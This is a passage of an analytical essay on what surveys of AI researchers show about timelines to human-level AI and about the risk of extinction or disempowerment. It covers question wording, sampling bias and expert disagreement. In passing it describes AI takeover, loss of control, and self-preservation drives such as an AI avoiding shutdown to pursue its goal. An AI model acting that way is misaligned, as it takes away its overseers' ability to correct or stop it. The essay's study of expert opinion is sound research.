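His most consequential change is to put the HLMI and FAOL answers together. He treats them as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight, repeatedly sampling from the smaller FAOL group to make up the numbers. With the median and the flexible curves, the result is a 50% date of 2073:

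| 2023 answers used | How combined | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL | flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The combined date is 26 years later than the commonly cited 2047. The range from 20% to 80% is also narrower than for HLMI alone, 55 years instead of 79, even though the calculation now includes people who answered a question with much later dates. The range is narrower because the calculation uses the median, which largely ignores how extreme the most extreme answers are. It isn't evidence that the experts are more certain than they seemed.

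Adamczewski's reason for mixing the two questions is that readers will remember one number whatever the organisers do, and so far they have remembered the early one. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported an HLMI or FAOL date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. A reader of that literature could easily conclude that researchers expect machines to take over all human work around 2047, without learning that the same survey also produced a date of 2116.

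One objection to the 2073 figure is that it averages answers to questions that people evidently understood differently. If most respondents misread the FAOL question, including their answers makes the forecast worse. Adamczewski replies that the organisers already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. Anyone who refuses to combine different wordings would also have to give up 2047 and report 2040 and 2057 separately.

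That is a fair reply, but it is a better argument against 2047 than for 2073. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which wording is better, but they aren't evidence that the truth is halfway between. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in the median. He is much surer that charts should show how widely the respondents disagree. AI Impacts plans to use his code for future rounds, so readers will need to check whether a new headline date reflects new opinions or a new method.

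### What holds under every wording

Forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 whichever way the organisers asked. The 50% date came forward by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL. When Grace and colleagues tested the fixed-probabilities answers, leaving out the most extreme ones, the average time to a 50% chance fell by about 12 years for HLMI (confidence interval 8 to 17) and about 38 years for FAOL (13 to 62). Even the 2023 respondents who got the fixed-years version, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

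The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, so more than half of the 48-year drop that followed only reversed that change.

The uncertainty also remains in every version of the question. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Some of this spread exists because they were answering different questions, but people who saw the same wording also disagreed widely. Among those asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, 15% said 7 years or less and 15% said 50 years or more.

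The survey does not support a single year as "the experts' date". Someone can quote 2040 from it to make human-level AI sound close, or 2116 to make it sound remote. Adamczewski recommends giving two points instead, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is better because it shows the uncertainty, but these dates also depend on his choices. The organisers' method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031 and 2110 for the same probabilities. If a government would race if the 50% date were 2040 but wait if it were 2057, its decision would depend on the format of the questionnaire.

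## How large a risk do researchers report, and how far does wording change it?

The best-known risk figure from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad. Three of the four questions about this risk had a median answer of 5%, and the other had 10%. These answers seem less sensitive to wording than the timelines, which shift by decades, but all four questions asked for a percentage. When another research group asked members of the public for odds instead, the typical estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by a factor of about 600,000.

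### The four questions

Nearly everyone who took the survey answered two questions that mention extinction. In the first, they divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

At the end of the survey, each person got one of three further questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances". A narrower version gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the last version repeated the general one but added "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these results:

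| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(The paper sometimes describes the last column as the people who gave *more* than 10%. That can't be right, because if 51% had gone above 10% on the loss-of-control question, its median would be above 10% too.)

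The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. At least a quarter put the general risk at 19% or more, and at least a quarter put the risk from loss of control at 29% or more.

In 2022, when far fewer people saw the general and loss-of-control questions, the medians were the same as in 2023 and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. Answers to the question about long-run impact changed more. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. These answers give no sign that the publicity around ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 made researchers more afraid of catastrophe. Researchers had already become less hopeful by 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the median chance of an "extremely good" outcome was 20% in 2016 but 10% in 2022 and 2023, while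 the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every round.

### A part larger than the whole

If people lose control of an AI system and it destroys humanity, then an AI advance has destroyed humanity. The general question also covers other routes, such as a government using AI to design a weapon that kills far more people than it intended. For any one person, therefore,

P(outcome through loss of control) ≤ P(outcome from AI by any route)

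The answers came out the other way round, with both a higher median and a higher mean for loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, as with HLMI and FAOL, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Given the published spread of the answers, two groups with the same true average would have means this far apart less than once in a hundred surveys. The smaller 2022 samples also differed in the same direction.

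The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. The share answering at least 10% was 47% on the general question and 51% on the loss-of-control question, a four-point difference that doubled the median.

Two explanations for the remaining gap seem plausible. One is that a named cause is easier to imagine. Someone asked about "future AI advances" has to think of ways AI could end humanity, and may not think of many, whereas the narrower question gives them one.

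The other explanation is that some people misread the narrower question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control advanced AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control, and a 25% chance that this would then end in extinction or disempowerment. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, but someone who misreads the question will write 25%. The organisers could test this by asking for the two probabilities separately.

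Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it should, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Taken literally, these means put almost 90% of the risk within the next century, but people given no deadline may just not think much further ahead than that.

The answers about long-run impact also don't match the answers to the three direct questions. "Extremely bad" outcomes ought to include extinction and permanent disempowerment along with other disasters, and respondents to the long-run question had to assume that HLMI exists, which should raise the risk. Yet their mean answer was 9%, well below the mean for each direct question. This time the same people answered both kinds of question, so some of them were inconsistent, unless they regarded disempowerment as only "on balance bad" or were worried about AI less capable than HLMI.

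The question format probably explains much of the difference between 9% and 16%. Someone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to take every point for disaster from the other four, while someone who answers a single question about extinction has nothing to weigh it against. It is hard to say which format is better, but the mean depends on the layout of the question as well as on what people believe.

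### What "disempowerment" adds

The direct questions combine two outcomes, human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the second, people could still be alive but would have permanently lost any real say in their future, for example because AI systems made every important decision and nobody could take that power back.

AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one question to cover any future that is effectively the end of humanity. It acknowledges that nobody can separate the two in the answers. A respondent who wrote 5% might have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or 0.1% and 4.9%. AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction is the smaller part, since some respondents described other kinds of disaster in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. The headlines about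 a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what the survey found.

The distinction between extinction and disempowerment matters for policy. An engineered virus could kill everyone without any AI system having power over people. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without anyone dying, through many decisions to let machines run things that the machines run well. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help guard against an engineered virus but would do nothing to prevent disempowerment.

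### Optimists who allow for disaster

More than half of the respondents who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Overall, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely, 48% did so, which is 33% of all respondents.

Similarly, 59% of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. One in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

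A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe may still not sympathise with public fears. In the survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents were similarly divided about the alignment problem, which the survey introduced with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority (54%) called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today.

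A typical respondent expects things to go well but thinks there is a small chance that they will go about as badly as possible, so neither "researchers fear extinction" nor "researchers are optimistic" is a good summary. Even a 5% chance of disaster is a serious risk, and few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that the focus was on how much to worry when it should have been on careful analysis of each risk.

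One of his complaints is that some questions tell respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. This fairly describes the question about long-run impact, but it can't explain the 5%. The three direct questions don't make this assumption, so a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0%. The mean answers to those questions were still higher.

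Dietterich complains more broadly that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. Someone who has never considered the matter may feel that 0% would look closed-minded and write a modest 5% instead. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. It also looked separately at people who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median on the direct questions was also 5%.

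AI Impacts uses this last result to show that worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure, and it is good evidence for that. It is a weaker reply to Dietterich, since people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject may give the same number as everyone else because the question itself suggests it.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that this draws attention away from more urgent problems. The loss-of-control version of the question does specify a broad mechanism, and researchers gave it the highest probabilities. A more precise question might therefore raise the estimates, but it might also lower them if it described the mechanism in enough detail for people to find fault with it.

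O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking them for predictions hides the diversity and uncertainty of their views. The charge of hiding diversity seems overstated, because ESPAI publishes how widely its answers vary. But respondents can only disagree about the probabilities of outcomes that the organisers chose.

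Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, replies to the critics that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that people used to assume nobody working in AI worried about this. If that were true, the public would have a good reason to relax, but the survey shows that it is false.

This defends the survey well as a study of opinion, since thousands of researchers could have entered 0% and most did not, but it does much less to show that 5% is an accurate measure of the danger. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully, and the survey did not require them to give reasons. An estimate made in a minute may be sincere and still contain little information about the actual danger.

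### One in 30 million

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute also put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, who were members of the public and not AI researchers. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, says they came largely from the United Kingdom and the United States.

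When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including these:

- a coin landing on tails (1 in 2)
- being killed by lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million)

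It then asked them to estimate each risk by filling in X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median estimates became 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The estimate for AI had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, roughly the population of Bangladesh. A chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270, spread over the rest of the century. A government that believed the 2% estimate would treat AI as an emergency, but at 1 in 30 million it would put other problems first.

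The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. Odds make it easy to write a very small number, whereas people rarely see percentages below 1%. The examples may also have influenced the answers, because both medians are close to the figure for the newborn president. Perhaps the graduates looked for the example that seemed about as far-fetched as extinction and wrote a similar number. If so, the examples pulled the estimates down, much as a percentage scale may pull them up, and neither version gives a reliable figure.

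It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI researchers. In a reply to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom had already formed views on these topics, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This sounds right, but even if the effect on researchers were a thousand times weaker, it would reduce ESPAI's 5% to less than 0.01%.

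AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that its respondents meant what they wrote:

- Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which can't all be clumsy attempts to express a tiny number.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of very capable machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, although they have presumably come across other examples of rare events.
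- To its knowledge, the effect has appeared in only one experiment, and the lower answers may not be the more accurate ones.

The first two arguments are unconvincing because the problem isn't rounding. The graduates didn't round to 0% or 1% either. Their median was 2% for AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, and people from the same sample later wrote numbers in the millions. The third argument is better, but people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their high estimates may have led them to think about it rather than the reverse. The fourth is a good reason for caution in both directions. Somebody should run the experiment on AI researchers, showing some of them odds without examples and others percentages with examples.

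A commenter on the essay *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* has a more radical explanation. The commenter thinks that most machine learning researchers have no existing belief that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe, and only come up with a number when asked. This fits the experiment well, since people with no settled estimate have to build one from whatever the question provides. The near-identical results of 2022 and 2023 don't refute it, because different people making up numbers in response to the same question may well produce the same average each time.

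### A main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues report a University College London survey that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" but did not ask for probabilities of disaster. The team analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, of which 3,718 answered the open question. It sorted each of these answers by hand into up to three of 51 categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
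|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The team's 3% figure counts only the row for existential risk. ESPAI's direct questions also cover disempowerment, and one is about failure to control AI. The last three rows add up to 8.4%, or slightly less if some answers fall into more than one row. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes that more people worried about the control or alignment of future AI than named existential risk.

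The other categories may also include some large disasters. Karanam reports that few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant, so "bad actors" could be people who write fake reviews or people who build biological weapons. Still, most of these researchers are more troubled by what people will do with AI than by what AI might do on its own. They were also positive about the technology, with 87% saying that its benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

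O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure helps correct the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it is very weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, the share naming extinction would be 0%.

ESPAI contains evidence that these attitudes go together. In it, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern. The same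 researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent numbers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants included researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists, and the study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

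The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks, they gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The average was 16.6% for competition between developers or states, which could lead them to release unsafe systems.

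In the second scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The probabilities fell to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to about 7% for competition. Five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These reductions are hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario's description short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

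"Catastrophic" is defined broadly here. A risk qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold was $10 billion in an early version, but Saeri and colleagues raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. Even with the higher threshold, a type of fraud costing a little over $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic if an expert added up the losses over five years. The next level down ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level.

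A stricter threshold gives much smaller numbers. For the same year, 2030, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The threshold surely explains a lot of the difference, but not all of it, because the forecasters were also different people answering three years earlier.

The 18 figures can't be added up either. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and all 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous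 capabilities and weapons.

### How one person could give all three answers

A researcher who reads about a new deepfake scandal every week might say that misinformation is her biggest worry about AI. She might also see a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, a 0.1% chance that it will do so by 2030, and a 20% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

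A researcher could, without contradicting herself, be among the 97% who did not name existential risk in the University College London survey, give the median answer in ESPAI, and answer close to the average on weapons and cyberattacks in the Delphi study. The first survey asked about her main worry, which depends on what she sees around her and what she thinks people neglect, as well as on probability. The other two asked for probabilities of different events over different periods.

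The Delphi study shows the same difference between worry and severity within a single panel. All participants chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks by this measure and twentieth by expected severity.

Over the same period, the probabilities do have to follow an order. Extinction would kill far more than a million people, and the Delphi definition also includes financial and political disasters, so

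P(extinction) ≤ P(more than a million deaths) ≤ P(Delphi catastrophe)

Someone who gave a 5% chance to extinction by 2030 but only a 2% chance to a catastrophe, as the Delphi study defines it, by the same year would be contradicting themselves. Comparing ESPAI with the Delphi study can't reveal this kind of contradiction, because ESPAI's shortest period is 100 years and the Delphi study covers five. The Delphi figures can't confirm ESPAI's either, because an expert could give a 20% chance to a $100 billion loss by 2030 and a zero chance to extinction.

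## Who answers, and do different groups of experts agree?

Roughly 40% of the researchers who took the 2023 ESPAI gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but 85% of the people invited did not answer. If worried researchers were three times as likely as the rest to respond, the share among everyone invited would be about 18%. A response bias that large is unlikely, and the differences between groups of experts matter more. In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave a median risk of 25%, and all of them expected human-level AI sooner than ESPAI's combined forecast.

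### How far the missing 85% could move the result

If the 85% who didn't answer were simply busy, the 15% who did would be as good as a random sample.

Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the true share who see a risk of 10% or more could be anywhere from 6% (0.15 × 40%), if none of the nonrespondents do, to 91%, if all of them do. To narrow that range, we have to assume a limit on how strongly opinion could have affected the decision to respond.

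Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% risk, *q* the true share among everyone invited, and *k* how many times as likely these worried people were to respond as the rest. Then

*s* = *kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

which rearranges to

*q* = *s* / [*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)]

With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 3, this gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.8), or about 18%. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 182 are worried. A third of the worried researchers answer (60 people), but only 11% of the others do (90 people). Of the 150 respondents, 40% are then worried.

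| How likely worried researchers were to respond, compared with the rest | True share giving at least a 10% risk |
|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a critic argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, and that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a threefold effect of opinion on response rates was implausibly large, because the invitation described the topic only as progress in AI. Response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between academics and industry, or between junior and senior authors, and he thought opinion would have no larger effect. He concluded that the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%".

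This seems about right, although nobody has measured the effect of opinion directly. Even in the threefold case, more than 3,000 of the 18,459 researchers who received the invitation would see a risk of at least 10%.

The widely cited median of 5% is less reliable. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance. If they were just 1.4 times as likely to respond as other researchers, the true median would be below 5%. So it is safer to say that a substantial minority of researchers see a serious risk than to say what the median researcher thinks.

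### What the organisers checked

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher.

These imbalances matter only if the groups hold different views, and mostly they don't. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as among all respondents. The share was somewhat lower (48%) among those with at least 20 years in their field. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers.

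Job titles and citation counts can't reveal what the missing people believe, but a few other facts limit how much particular kinds of bias could matter:

- **People who looked and left.** Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Even if every one of them would have given a risk below 10%, counting them would only lower the 40% to 34%.
- **Sceptics who refused.** In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined to say why, and 12 did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI. AI Impacts says that perhaps 10% of non-respondents could have stayed away because of their opinions, though it doubts the figure is that high. If all of these people saw a risk below 10%, the 40% would become about 37%.
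- **Enthusiasts.** A few people wrote to make sure that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them gave a risk of at least 10%, removing them would lower the 40% to 33%.

These assumptions are deliberately extreme. Together, the three would lower the share to about a quarter, the same as if worried researchers had been twice as likely to respond.

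A better check would be to get answers from people who ignored the first invitation. AI Impacts suggests paying some of them much more than $50, but money may not be enough. Grace says the response rate, if anything, went down when the team offered $100 the year before.

### Tools and agents

Even a perfect sample would show only what the average researcher thinks, and some disagreements have little to do with who answered. Severin Field investigated the causes of these disagreements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses.

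Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found that the answers form two clusters. Some people see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, which will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The average answers differed by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

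| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

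The safety researchers stand out, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from a fellowship programme in which Field also took part. The two camps also overlap more than their names suggest. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated in public debate.

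The disagreement matters for policy because it concerns what kind of thing AI is. A government that expects AI to be a tool will worry about who controls it, and may want to get it first. Getting it first is much less attractive if the government expects an agent that nobody can switch off.

### Does familiarity bring insight?

Field also tested how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate goals. An AI system that is trying to cure a disease, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't cure anything once it is off. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, but this doesn't match the detailed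 results.)

The least concerned people were also the least familiar with these ideas. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

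Worry about AI could also come first and lead people to read about AI safety and learn its terms, since few people learn the vocabulary of a field they think is mistaken.

Several of the results make me doubt that familiarity does most of the work:

- The relationship is weak. Knowing "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.
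- Familiarity with the much better-known "AI alignment problem" was hardly related to any of the main beliefs, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.04. The specialist terms may partly measure who belongs to the AI safety community.
- About half of respondents (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most knew little or nothing of the term for the argument behind this. People can evidently have the idea without the name.

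ESPAI has the same ambiguity. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of very capable machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

An experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field's survey included a small one. Each person read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is weak evidence against the view that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is unlikely to change opinions formed over a career. A full course on AI safety,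 with places assigned by lottery, would be a much better test.

### AI companies and universities

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 of the interviews, researchers said it makes other risks worse, since faster AI research brings them on sooner. In 17, they worried that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. In six, they raised the concentration of power, and one former company researcher feared that the first developer to automate its research could gain permanent control over AI's future.

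The team invited 182 people and chose many of them because they worked on the subject. Of the 25 who took part, seven had written about AI that improves itself or automates research, eight came through conference workshops on related topics, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. People who study a possibility are more likely than others to think it important, so the result of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

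The interviews are more useful for comparing companies with universities. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, and nine were academics. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more likely to expect major obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

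Company researchers told the interviewers that they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false as their models improved. If that explains the gap, outsiders should move towards the companies' view. But the interviews also suggest reasons unrelated to better evidence. Believers tend to leave universities for the companies, whose leaders encourage discussion of these scenarios. The companies also depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academics have a reason to play the idea down, because one who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

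The gap in evidence between academics and company researchers may grow. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Academics would then judge progress from weaker models than the ones company researchers use every day.

ESPAI found no such gap in risk estimates, with a median of 5% in both industry and academia. But its "industry" group covers far more than a few leading companies, and estimating the danger from AI is different from predicting how quickly it will automate research.

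The divide may have narrowed recently. Conitzer, an academic, remembers three distinct groups at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California: people from technology companies, cautious academics and futurists. After an event in October 2026, he wrote that people were harder to sort into such groups. He found academics still a little more cautious, but AI could already do so much that the discussion required less speculation. This is one person's impression, and the most sceptical academics probably didn't attend, because a safety organisation hosted the event.

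### AI safety leaders

The highest estimates come from people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed the people due to attend and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

| | AI safety leaders, 2026 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date | 2033, for over 90% of jobs | 2047 for every task, 2116 for every job |
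| Median risk | 25%, by 2100 | 5%, within 100 years |
| Mean risk | 34% | 14.4% |

The two surveys asked different questions. The summit survey defined AGI as a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. This is close to ESPAI's FAOL but leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs, and that difference alone could make the forecast date decades earlier. The summit's risk question was broader than ESPAI's and covered human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics.

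Wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 59 summit respondents gave 50% dates for AGI ranging from 2027 to 2045, all earlier than ESPAI's combined date for HLMI. Two more years of rapid progress probably explain some of this gap, but selection surely explains a lot of it. People who think advanced AI is far away or harmless are unlikely to spend their careers trying to prevent it from destroying humanity. The organisers warn that the respondents are self-selected.

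One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing certain ideas and then given them essays promoting those ideas. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Either way, these 59 answers are not independent confirmation that the danger is large.

They still disagree about the danger, despite being a selected group. Their risk estimates run from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lie between 14% and 50%. They agree much more about timing. When asked for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, the middle half of their answers fall between 2031 and 2036. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk, but the correlation between year and risk was weak (−0.25).

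They also disagreed about what to fear. Seventy-three percent wanted their community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average they wanted slightly less spent on preventing a takeover by AI itself, although those with the shortest timelines leaned towards more. US-China relations were among the four fields they most often chose for significant extra resources, and technical safety research ranked tenth out of fourteen.

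### Researchers in different countries

An agreement to slow AI development would need at least China and the United States to take part, so it would help to know whether Chinese and American researchers see the same dangers. There is very little evidence on this.

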